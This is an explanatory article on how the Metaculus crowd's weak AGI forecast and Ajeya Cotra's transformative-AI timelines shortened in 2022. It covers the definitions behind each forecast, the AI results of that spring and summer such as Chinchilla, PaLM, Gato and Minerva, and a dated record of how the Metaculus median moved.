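# How crowd AGI forecasts and a compute-based forecast shortened in 2022

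## The two forecasts and what each one measures

In 2022, the dates in two prominent forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence moved about ten years earlier. The first forecast came from users of Metaculus, a website where volunteers post and revise their own estimates. In April, their date for a first "weakly general" AI fell from the early 2040s to 2033, with most of the change in a single week, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a column on prediction markets. The second came from Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, who had built one of the best-known models of AI timelines. In a blog post that August, she moved her median date for "transformative AI" from about 2050 to about 2040.

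The crowd and Cotra forecast different events and used different methods. Both may have shortened their forecasts by a decade in response to the same news, since several laboratories announced striking results in spring 2022. Cotra's personal forecast is also often confused with a third date, the output of the model she built in 2020.

### The crowd's date

On Metaculus questions about dates, each user submits a probability distribution, spreading 100% across the possible dates instead of naming a single year. Users earn points for accuracy and can revise their forecasts at any time. Metaculus combines the distributions into one forecast, called the community prediction, which gives more weight to recent forecasts.

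The date that people quote from it is the median, the point that splits the probability in half. A median of 2033 means that the event is as likely to come before 2033 as after it (or never). It does not mean that anyone expects the event in 2033 in particular. In an August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), for example, the median was 19 April 2027. A quarter of the probability fell before 9 January 2026 and a quarter after 5 June 2030, including 2.3% after the year 2200. That 2.3% barely affects the median but would alone add about four years to an average, which is a good reason to quote medians for questions like this.

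This is the weak AGI question. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the all-round competence of a person.) Metaculus opened it on 18 January 2020 under a grander title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* To count, one system must be able to do four things:

- pass, reliably, a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges converse with hidden humans and programs and try to tell them apart;
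- score 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve (if the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big, what is too big?);
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
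- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 of its rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus requires a single system, not four specialised programs bundled together. The system must be integrated enough that it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report on its progress during the game. The question resolves on a direct demonstration or on a confident, credible statement by the developers. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it. The resolution date is the day a public description of the system and its capabilities first appears, so a system that a laboratory kept to itself would leave the question open.

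Metaculus called the four tasks easy for a typical college-educated person. Astral Codex Ten described them as advanced things that AI could not yet do, but well short of full equivalence with humans. In April 2022, some readers pointed out that AI systems had nearly solved each task individually, and that a system that could do all four still could not automate all human work.

Metaculus opened a harder version, the strong AGI question, on 23 August of the same year as *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). Its Turing test lasts two hours, allows images and audio as well as text, and is adversarial, meaning that the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, average 90% on a broad question-and-answer benchmark with no subject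 below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. The tasks no longer have to be easy for a typical graduate. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, copied the wording for its own *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which requires only that "at least some humans" can complete them. Manifold labels its figure "expected", which usually means an average, so dates from the two sites may differ even where the wording is identical.

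The forecast that fell to 2033 was for the weak question. Accounts that call it a forecast of "AGI" without qualification overstate what the forecasters were claiming.

### Cotra's date

Cotra forecast a change in the world rather than AI's performance on a list of tests. In an interview with Daniel Filan, host of a podcast on AI safety research, she defined transformative AI (TAI) as software with as much impact as the industrial or agricultural revolution. She made this measurable by requiring economic growth ten times faster than today's, which is roughly 30% a year. At that rate, the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

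She deliberately left the form of the software open. It could be one program or many, and she wanted to avoid arguments about whether a machine has feelings or can love. She conceded to Filan that this made her description less concrete. Holden Karnofsky, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, was more specific in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, where he described AI that can automate all of the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

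Cotra built the biological anchors model to forecast when TAI will arrive, and released it as a draft in September 2020. For each future year, the model gives the probability that somebody could afford to train a transformative AI. Its inputs are estimates of how much computation the training would take, based on biological quantities such as the computing power of the human brain, and projections of how quickly training methods will improve, how quickly computing will get cheaper, and how much the biggest spender will pay. The biological estimates (the "anchors") differ widely, and Cotra told Filan that the range for the computation needed spans about 22 orders of magnitude. According to a guide to the model by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, she divided 90% of her weight among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are much too low.

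The model estimates when the computing power to train transformative AI (TAI) will become affordable, which Cotra used as a proxy for when TAI will arrive. She told Filan that the proxy might be wrong in either direction. TAI could arrive earlier if a collection of specialised programs transformed the economy before any single program could, or later if suitable data and training environments weren't ready when the computing power was. Karnofsky called the model the forecast he found most informative about TAI, but counted its complexity and many uncertain assumptions against its reliability.

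The model's median, the year by which it gives a 50% chance that TAI is affordable to train, is reported as both 2052 and about 2050. These are almost certainly the same result. Summaries of the report tend to quote the calculated year, 2052, along with a 10% chance by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, rounded the median to "~2050" and gave a probability of roughly 15% by 2036. Rounding was reasonable because the estimates were uncertain. When Cotra (2020) released *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described them as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the report's key graphs on social media, since its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view and might contain errors. The model's median was 2040 with more aggressive inputs and 2090 with more conservative ones, so a two-year rounding difference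 does not matter. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective, instead rounds the median to "the 2050s" and says that a date so late no longer seems plausible.

Confusing the model's forecast with Cotra's own is more serious. Her personal median is the year by which she gave a 50% chance of TAI, all things considered. In 2020 the distinction hardly mattered because, as Cotra wrote, the model's results were "roughly close" to her overall view, which moved around them from day to day. In a January 2021 podcast interview, she put her median at 2055. By August 2022 her personal median had fallen to about 2040. She discussed inputs to the model that she would now change, but she published no recalculated curve, and the model appears not to have been officially re-run that year.

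This 2040 date is easy to confuse with earlier ones, because the model had already produced the same date more than once. The aggressive setting of 2020 gave it, and so did a variant by Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, which Ajeya Cotra described in a Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2021. Costa added the hypothesis that a scaled-up version of GPT-3 (OpenAI's large language model of 2020) would be enough for TAI. With every other assumption unchanged, the median moved to 2040. Someone who took that hypothesis seriously could therefore have reached 2040 more than a year before the results of spring 2022.

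| Quantity | Event it dates | Where it comes from | In 2020 | In 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model median | TAI becomes affordable to train | A calculation from Cotra's inputs | 2052 | No official new value |
| Personal median | TAI arrives | Cotra's judgement, all things considered | About 2050 | About 2040 (August) |
| Community prediction, weak AGI question | One publicly known system passes four tests | Metaculus users, combined | 2033 at one point | Early 2040s, then 2033 (April) |

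### Comparing the two

In the summer of 2022, the crowd's forecast was about 2033 and Cotra's was 2040. This does not mean she was seven years more sceptical. When a reader asked her during the 2021 session about a wider gap, between her 2055 and a Metaculus date of 2035, she said Metaculus's weaker definition was probably part of the reason. She thought 2035 was a reasonable median for the system Metaculus described, and that her own best guess for that system might be even sooner.

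Either event could come first. A program could pass the four tests without much effect on economic growth, and a collection of specialised systems could transform the economy even if no single system met the conditions of the weak AGI question. Most people would expect a program to pass the four tests first, and that seems right, but it is a prediction about how AI will develop and does not follow from the definitions.

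Some of the gap may still be real disagreement. In the same answer, Cotra listed points on which people with earlier TAI dates disagreed with her, including whether a scaled-up GPT-3 would count as transformative. Because the two published medians are for different events, comparing them does not reveal how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from beliefs about AI.

Changes in the forecasts are easier to compare, because each forecast can be measured against its own earlier version. The four tests were the same at the end of April 2022 as at the beginning, so the community prediction did not fall because of a new definition of the event. The fall could have come from new evidence, new reasoning about old evidence, or the arrival of different forecasters. The comparison is slightly less exact for Cotra, who kept the term TAI but by 2022 pictured a lower bar for reaching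 it. That lower bar accounts for some of the ten years by which her forecast shortened. Both forecasts can still be compared on whether they moved earlier, when, and after what news.

Both forecasts shortened by about ten years, but that was a larger share of the crowd's timeline than of Cotra's. The crowd went from roughly twenty years away to roughly ten, which Astral Codex Ten described as using up half of the remaining timeline. Cotra went from 28 years away to 18, a cut of a little over a third, and took two years to do so.

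Metaculus keeps a running record of the community prediction, so the April fall can be dated to within days. Cotra reported her median only occasionally. She introduced the August 2022 post as a list of fairly gradual changes since 2020, and said she wrote it because it seemed a good moment to take stock, not because her view had changed sharply. She may therefore have come to believe the new number well before she published it.

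## The AI results of spring and summer 2022

Google, its sister company DeepMind, and OpenAI published seven results between late March and the end of June 2022 that could have moved the two forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reported the crowd's big drop on 18 April, so Gato and Minerva, which came later, can't have caused it. Cotra published in August and could have taken all seven results into account.

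| First public (2022) | System | Developer | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Chinchilla | DeepMind | Better performance for the same training computation |
| 1 April | Socratic Models | Google | Existing models working together through text, with no new training |
| 4 April | PaLM | Google | A language model with 540 billion parameters |
| 4 April | SayCan | Google | A language model choosing a robot's next action |
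| 6 April | DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | Realistic pictures from written descriptions |
| 12 May | Gato | DeepMind | One network for 604 tasks |
| 30 June | Minerva | Google | Correct answers to half of a set of competition maths problems |

Some of these systems could do things that earlier ones could not, and others made a known ability cheaper. The lower cost matters just as much to a forecaster whose model estimates when something will become affordable.

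### Chinchilla and PaLM

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. A developer with a fixed computing budget can train a bigger network, with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or train on more text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so doubling the number of parameters on the same budget means halving the text.

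In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra computation to make models larger. For ten times the computation, they suggested a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the advice by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways:

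- They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time. For every amount of computation, they then picked the run with the lowest loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text.
- They fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and varied the size of the model within each. On a graph of loss against size, each budget produces a valley. Models that are too small lack capacity, models that are too big see too little text, and the best size is at the bottom.
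- They fitted a formula to all the runs, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict text completely. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the text does. Minimising the total at a fixed budget gives the best split.

All three methods gave nearly the same answer. The best model size grows with the compute budget raised to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method, so with ten times the computation, the model should be about three times bigger and train on about three times as much text. Kaplan's exponent was 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model and should fall over the planned length of the run. Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short runs perform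 worse than they could have and biased the conclusion towards bigger models.

They then tested the prediction at full scale. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, they calculated that the best model would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens and called it Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. Because it was a quarter of Gopher's size, it also took much less compute to run.

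Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at this scale, which is weak evidence for a law that people would extrapolate much further. They also warned that some of Chinchilla's advantage at predicting text might come from test passages in its larger training set, so they put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench. The result has held up reasonably well. In *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), a different team using a different dataset also found that about 20 tokens per parameter, Chinchilla's ratio, was close to optimal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is best only for minimising training loss at a fixed budget. A company that expects to run its model billions of times may prefer a smaller one trained for longer.

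Chinchilla was mostly better at things that language models could already do, but DeepMind achieved this with the same amount of training computation it had used for Gopher. For a model of a given size, however, the recommended amount of computation went up. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a trillion-parameter model would be the best use of computation only if it were trained on 21 trillion tokens, with about 221 times Gopher's computation. Cotra's model starts from estimates of how big a brain-like network would be, so Chinchilla does not simply make it predict an earlier date.

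Google announced PaLM six days after Chinchilla, still following the older approach of building very large models. It designed PaLM to learn hundreds of text tasks from a few examples in the prompt. One reader, in an online discussion of *A Generalist Agent*, estimated that training PaLM took 8.4 million hours on Google's TPU v4 chips and cost more than $11 million. At the chips' full rated speed of 275 trillion operations a second, that would be about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure must be lower, since training runs never reach full speed. By Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a slightly smaller model, with 520 billion parameters, would need 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP and 11 trillion tokens.

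PaLM was much too big for its compute budget by the standard DeepMind had just published. Anyone who read both papers that week could conclude that Google's next model might be considerably better with the same compute. I think this was a stronger reason to shorten a forecast than either result alone.

### DALL-E 2, SayCan and Socratic Models

OpenAI described DALL-E 2 in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022). The model builds on CLIP, an earlier model that represents pictures and captions in a common numerical form. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, CLIP learned from roughly 650 million captioned images. One part of DALL-E 2 turns a caption into CLIP's representation of a suitable picture, and a second part draws a picture to match. DALL-E 2 showed a new level of ability, which anyone could judge by looking at its pictures.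 But none of the four tests in the weak AGI question involves drawing, so DALL-E 2 could affect that forecast only as evidence of how fast AI was progressing.

SayCan, which Google's researchers presented in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), uses a language model to choose among skills a robot has already learned. The language model rates how much each skill would help with the request, and a second component estimates whether the robot can carry it out from where it is. The researchers improved the robot just by swapping in a better language model. If that holds generally, spending on text models will also lead to some progress in robotics.

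In *Socratic Models* (2022), another Google team combined the abilities of existing vision, language and sound models by having them exchange text, with no additional training. This raised the score on one image-captioning benchmark from 11.3 to 38.9 and on a video-search benchmark from 40.7 to 44.7. Because the system was a bundle of separate programs, however, it would have been an awkward candidate for the weak AGI question.

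### Gato and the argument about transfer

Gato was a more natural candidate. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) converted text, images, button presses and robot arm movements into one kind of token sequence, then trained a single network to predict the next token, much as a language model does. When the predicted token stands for an action, Gato performs that action. DeepMind kept the network to 1.2 billion parameters so that it could react fast enough to control a real robot.

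Gato learned almost everything by imitation. For most of the simulated tasks, DeepMind trained specialist programs by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a score as the reward), recorded them, and trained Gato on the recordings. The team scored Gato on a scale from 0% for random play to 100% for the specialist's performance. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It averaged 93% at following instructions in a simple grid world but only 31% on the main set of Atari games.

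The 604 tasks were less varied than they might sound. Of these, 254 were levels of one 3D environment, DeepMind Lab. Nearly all of those levels used almost the same map and differed mainly in features like wall colours and lighting, although DeepMind had designed them to exercise a range of skills.

People disagreed about whether Gato showed transfer, meaning that learning some tasks made it better at others. Transfer should make each new task easier to learn than the last, which is much closer to what people mean by general intelligence than one model that merely holds hundreds of separate skills.

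Reed and colleagues tested this by keeping four tasks out of the training data. They trained a smaller version of Gato on different selections of the remaining data, then gave each version a few demonstrations of the missing task. They also included a network with no earlier training. The results were mixed:

- On two tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and a simulated assembly job, the version trained on everything did best. The version trained only on similar tasks came second. Training on text and images alone either did not help or did harm.
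- On a task in DeepMind Lab, collecting apples in the right order, training on other DeepMind Lab levels was already enough to get close to the maximum score. Text and images alone also helped here, perhaps because the simulated scenes look fairly natural.
- On the Atari game *Boxing*, the network with no earlier training seemed to do better than every pretrained version.

The most impressive result came from a real robot arm. Gato's training data showed the arm stacking red blocks on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the new task. Gato transferred what it had learned, but between two very similar tasks. In further simulated stacking experiments, the version trained only on stacking did best overall, so the hundreds of other tasks seem to have added little.

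Sceptics concluded that DeepMind had shown little more than that many existing programs could be compressed into one network. Oliver Sourbut, in *Gato's Generalisation*, argued that nothing in the paper was particularly surprising and that Gato was not progress towards general agents, though he said he was playing devil's advocate. Others answered that transfer might appear in bigger models. Reed and colleagues had tried three sizes and found that performance improved with size, but that does not show whether training on one task would start to help with very different ones. Academic reviews were more favourable. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) called Gato the first big attempt at a unified model for agents with bodies and described its results as beginning to show transfer, while *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, said that transfer to unseen tasks sometimes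 happened.

I think the sceptics were closer to right about the evidence in the paper. Gato's individual skills were old, although having so many in one network was new. A stronger reason to take Gato seriously is how little DeepMind spent on it. The reader who estimated PaLM's cost put Gato's at about $49,000, less than 1/200 as much, so DeepMind could clearly afford a much larger attempt.

### Minerva and the forecasts that it broke

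The last result was a surprise that can be measured against forecasts made in advance. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first year's predictions with the actual scores.

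| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | Somewhat above the forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat below the forecast |

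Steinhardt's own group had created MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from contests such as the AMC and AIME, which are American competitions for school students. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) lists seven subjects and five levels of difficulty in the set. The best system in August 2021 scored 6.9%. Forecasters expected a little over 50% by 2025, which surprised Steinhardt, who thought it was too optimistic. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% three years early, on the day the first forecasts closed.

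Minerva was a general language model that Google had trained further on scientific and mathematical text. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) reported that it solved nearly a third of more than 200 undergraduate-level problems in physics, chemistry, economics and other subjects, without a calculator or other outside tools. According to *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026), much of the gain came from having the model write out its reasoning and from generating many answers and selecting among them.

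Minerva's performance depended less on size than one might expect. The largest version had 540 billion parameters, like PaLM, but *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* puts its lead over the 62-billion-parameter version at only about seven points. Google got this new ability largely by making better use of a kind of model it already had. A forecaster in August 2021 who only extrapolated from bigger models would not have predicted most of this improvement.

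Hypermind's interface limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. One of them, Eli Lifland, thought this might have pushed the MMLU result outside his range, but he was about 90% sure that the MATH result would have beaten his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and no such limit on its answers. Minerva's score in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

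I think a commenter on Steinhardt's post made a better criticism, which is that the forecasters' ranges were too narrow from the start. Researchers had tried very few systems on MATH when the forecasters made their predictions, and scores on new benchmarks sometimes rise quickly. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

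Steinhardt's exercise is good evidence that language models were improving faster than informed people expected in 2021 and 2022. It is weaker evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress in general, because they overestimated progress on altered images in the same contest, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most of the medians in a later set of benchmark forecasts were fairly close.

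The two misses also became public at different times. Gopher's 60% on MMLU, which DeepMind published in December 2021, beat the contest's forecast for June 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues then printed the contest's forecasts next to Chinchilla's score, which beat even the one for June 2023. So anyone following MMLU knew before the crowd's April move that progress was faster than forecast. The much larger miss on MATH came at the end of June, so it could have influenced Cotra's forecast but not the crowd's April move.

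### How the results matched the four tests

No developer reported passing any of the four tests in the weak AGI question that spring or summer. The results most directly relevant to a particular test, Minerva's on mathematics and Gato's on Atari, came after the forecast fell in April.

Metaculus named Winogrande, a large set of Winograd-style puzzles, as an example of a suitable benchmark for its Winograd test. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla scored 74.9%, up from Gopher's 70.1%, without training on the puzzles. They also listed a score of 91.3% for the best system that had trained on them. A specialized system had therefore already passed the required 90%, but a general system had not. Chinchilla closed about a quarter of Gopher's gap to that threshold, which is real progress but hardly a reason by itself to move a forecast ten years earlier.

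The April results offered even less evidence about the SAT, and Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on the college mathematics section of MMLU. Minerva's results on MATH in June were stronger evidence, because many of the contest problems in MATH are harder than anything on the SAT, and Metaculus required a 75th-percentile score, which was about 600 out of 800 in 2016. However, Minerva worked from text, not from images of the pages.

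Gato made little progress on the question's requirement for the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, but not on this one. A version that DeepMind trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44 of 51 games, which suggests that training on many other kinds of task made the general version worse at Atari. Gato also learned Atari from recordings of specialists that had each trained for 200 million steps. Even if a step is a single frame, that is more than 900 hours of play at 60 frames a second, and the question allows only 100. Gato came closest to meeting the requirement for a single system, but Reed and colleagues said that its conversation was often superficial or wrong, so it could hardly have explained its answers.

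None of the developers attempted the last of the four, the Turing test. It may well be the hardest, because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the system fail, as *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued. Better language models presumably made a pass more likely, and both Chinchilla and PaLM appeared just before the crowd changed its forecast. But forecasters had to guess how far a higher score on exam questions would carry over to a conversation with a suspicious judge.

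## How the Metaculus dates moved, 2020 to 2022

In 2020, the crowd's median date for weakly general AI was at one point as early as 2032. It moved later during 2021, then dropped back to 2032 in April 2022. People watching the question wrote down the median at the time, and their notes show how it changed through the spring of 2022, in some weeks day by day.

### Which question the readings belong to

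Several of these notes call the forecast simply "AGI", which could mean either question. They do so because Metaculus first titled the weak AGI question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. In that original version, users had to say when the first AGI would be "developed and demonstrated". Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the later version, which has a new title but the same four tests. Forecasts from 2020 and the end of 2022 are therefore about the same event.

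The earliest readings come mostly from *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) and the comments below it. Leong wrote on 12 April 2022 that the date had reached 2036. One commenter warned that the question required one system to solve four tasks, which identifies it as the weak AGI question. Two others checked the graph's history and found that the date was 2032 in August and November 2020 and reached a high of 2047 in October 2021.

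Around 9 April, a user in another online discussion wrote that the forecast had moved from 2043 to 2039 in the past week and that there were 298 forecasters. That number fits the weak AGI question, which had 284 forecasters a month before Leong's post and 354 on the day he posted, according to one of his readers. The dates fit too, because the strong AGI question's median was still 2045 after it fell in April.

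The other sources name the question or describe its tests:

- *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a post on the blog New Savanna, started from Astral Codex Ten's figure of 2033. Its author then kept checking Metaculus and adding the new date, usually with the time of day, until December. The "2029" in the post's headline matches the readings from June and July.
- A reply to Gaensbauer (2022), in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, gave the medians and quartiles of both questions on 20 April.
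- Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an account of a forecasting tournament, recorded both medians on 31 October.
- The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news article from spring 2023, looked back at both questions.
- RTInsights' *Is Gato the Generalist AI We’ve Been Waiting For (or Fearing)?* reported the drop that followed Gato.

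| Date of reading | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Source | Results of 2022 since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open | The Decoder | |
| August 2020 | 2032 | | Leong (a reader) | |
| November 2020 | 2032 | | Leong (a reader) | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | Leong (a reader) | |
| Around March 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder | |
| About 2 April | 2043 | | A user's comment | Chinchilla, Socratic Models |
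| About 9 April | 2039 | | The same comment | PaLM, SayCan, DALL-E 2 |
| 12 April | 2036 | | Leong | |
| 18 April | 2033 | | Astral Codex Ten | |
| 20 April | 2032 | 2045 | Gaensbauer (a reply) | |
| 21 April | January 2032 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* | |
| Before the drop after Gato | June 2033 | | RTInsights | |
| 19 June | January 2029 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* | Gato |
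| 3 July | March 2029 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* | Minerva |
| 31 October | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar | |
| 9 December | October 2027 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* | |

Differences of a few months between rows mean little. On 19 April, the New Savanna blogger saw the forecast move from November 2032 at about two in the afternoon to 14 June 2032 at 4:42, with no news in between that would explain the change.

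### The fall set against the release dates

Some of the fall probably came before DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper. The median had been as high as 2047 in October 2021 and was 2043 at the start of April 2022, four days after publication. The whole four-year drop is unlikely to have happened in those four days, and The Decoder's figure of October 2042, from about the same time, suggests that the crowd had settled on the early 2040s. But 2047 was a peak, and the median may not have stayed there long. Astral Codex Ten described the median as drifting around the 2040s for the whole preceding year, so this early decline could be ordinary fluctuation.

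The steep drop began in the first week of April. Over about nineteen days, the median fell eleven years, from 2043 to January 2032. Astral Codex Ten described a similar but slightly faster drop, writing that the date "plummeted" in the week before 18 April.

The median did not visibly move in the first four days after Chinchilla came out. This is only weak evidence that Chinchilla had no effect, since a paper on how to split a training budget takes longer to understand than a set of generated images. The median first moved clearly, from 2043 to 2039, in the week when Google announced PaLM and SayCan and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Leong expected that recent papers were the cause and linked to four of them. The timing supports his explanation, but the results came out within nine days of each other, too close together to separate their effects.

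More than half of the April fall came after the last of these announcements. The median dropped another seven years, from 2039 to 2032, between about 9 and 21 April, and none of the seven results of that spring and summer appeared in those twelve days. Users may have needed time to read the papers and revise their forecasts. Public attention could also have contributed, because the median kept falling for at least three days after Astral Codex Ten's column reported the fall to a large readership.

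The rest of the distribution also moved. According to the reply to Gaensbauer, the middle half of the probability ran from 2026 to 2044 on 20 April. Forecasters now gave roughly a one in four chance that weak AGI would take until 2043 or longer, down from one in two at the beginning of the month.

If The Decoder's "a year ago" is close to right, the date for strong AGI fell by a similar amount, from mid-2057 around March to 2045 on 20 April. So the April results seem to have changed what users thought about AI progress in general, not only about the four tests. The same reply listed a third Metaculus question, on when AIs will be able to develop AI software. Its median was 2032 and its middle half ran from 2026 to 2045, almost exactly the figures for weak AGI.

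The second drop followed Gato in mid-May. RTInsights put the date before this drop at June 2033, over a year later than the median on 21 April, so either the median had moved later again or the article used a slightly older figure. By 19 June the median was 9 January 2029. The drop was therefore between three and four and a half years, and the crowd's date was for the first time clearly earlier than any it had given in 2020.

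The median fell about fourteen years from the start of April to 19 June. Between two-thirds and four-fifths of that drop came before Gato, depending on the starting point used for May.

Gato showed few new abilities, but it was directly relevant to the wording of the question. One forecaster said in an online discussion that he had mainly doubted whether anybody would bother to build one system for both language and games. Laboratories might well have been able to pass all four tests years before any of them tried to with a single program. After Gato combined those kinds of task, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. Before April, his date had already been eight years earlier than the community prediction of 2042, and he said that he deferred to the community to some extent.

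Minerva, by contrast, had no visible effect on the median. It was 5 March 2029 on 22 June, a week before Google published Minerva's mathematics results, and 21 March 2029 on 3 July, three days after. Three days is a short time, and the median did reach 2028 by the end of October, but one might have expected the result closest to the SAT test to move it more.

### Back to the level of 2020

The Metaculus median was 2032 in August 2020. It later rose, then fell back to January 2032 by 21 April 2022, after its three weeks of steepest decline. Astral Codex Ten noted that the median had returned to its earlier date and warned against making too much of the April drop for that reason. The column said the median had drifted up "a bit" in between, but by the readings of Leong's commenters it had risen by fifteen years.

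The Decoder reported a Metaculus date of 2050 in early 2020, when only about 20 people had forecast. The median must then have fallen by about eighteen years before August, more than it fell in April 2022. With so few forecasters, a handful of newcomers could have caused much of this first drop, so it is weak evidence of a considered response to GPT-3 or anything else.

The rise during 2021 is harder to explain. One of Leong's commenters asked whether users had been disappointed that OpenAI did not announce a GPT-4, and had then taken PaLM as its equivalent. That would account for both the rise and the fall. The forecast for the strong AGI question also moved to later dates during 2021. A participant in a later discussion of that question pointed out that 2021 was full of research supporting the idea that larger models keep getting better. On that view, nothing had happened to justify a longer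 forecast.

If the crowd could add fifteen years to its forecast without any discouraging result, part of the April drop may have been a correction of a mistake rather than a response to four or five papers. The papers could still have prompted that correction, but the size of the drop would then be a poor measure of how much evidence they contained.

This also changes what it means to say the crowd moved first. In August 2020, a month before Cotra released her draft, the crowd's date was already twenty years earlier than her model's median, though it was for an easier event. The crowd's date then moved later, from 2035 in early 2021 to a peak that October only five years earlier than her median.

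The crowd shortened its forecast in the spring of 2022, about four months before Cotra published her new one. By 21 April, its predicted date was fifteen years earlier than in October 2021, but the same as in August 2020. The expected wait had shrunk from twelve years to ten since August 2020 only because time had passed. Cotra's personal median moved ten years earlier over roughly the same period. The 2020 forecast is better evidence than the April 2022 one that the crowd saw short timelines early, but anyone who cites it must explain why the crowd then lengthened its forecast.

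### The trend in the strong AGI question

By March 2023, a reader of Chris Leong's post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* had used code by Rylan Schaeffer to plot the crowd's strong AGI forecasts against the day each was made, with a line fitted to them. On that line, the predicted date moved 5.5 years earlier with each year that passed. Because the present also moved a year later, the expected wait shrank by 6.5 years annually.

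The reader extended the line to the point where the forecast date and the day of the forecast would coincide, that is, where the crowd would expect AGI immediately. That point was 2025.77, or 9 October 2025. With t for the day of the forecast, the line is

forecast date = 2025.77 − 5.5 × (t − 2025.77).

The formula gives 2045 for 20 April 2022, which matches the date recorded in the reply to Gaensbauer. For late March 2023 it gives about 2040, some seven years later than the actual forecast, which Leong put about ten years away, in 2033.

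A single straight line also hides the shape of the data. Another participant in the thread saw an upside-down V, with the forecast drifting later through 2021 and then dropping "like a stone". The turn seemed to him to come around December 2021, which puzzled him. He could have attributed a turn in February 2022 or later to Chinchilla, PaLM, Gato or DALL-E 2, but none of them had come out by December.

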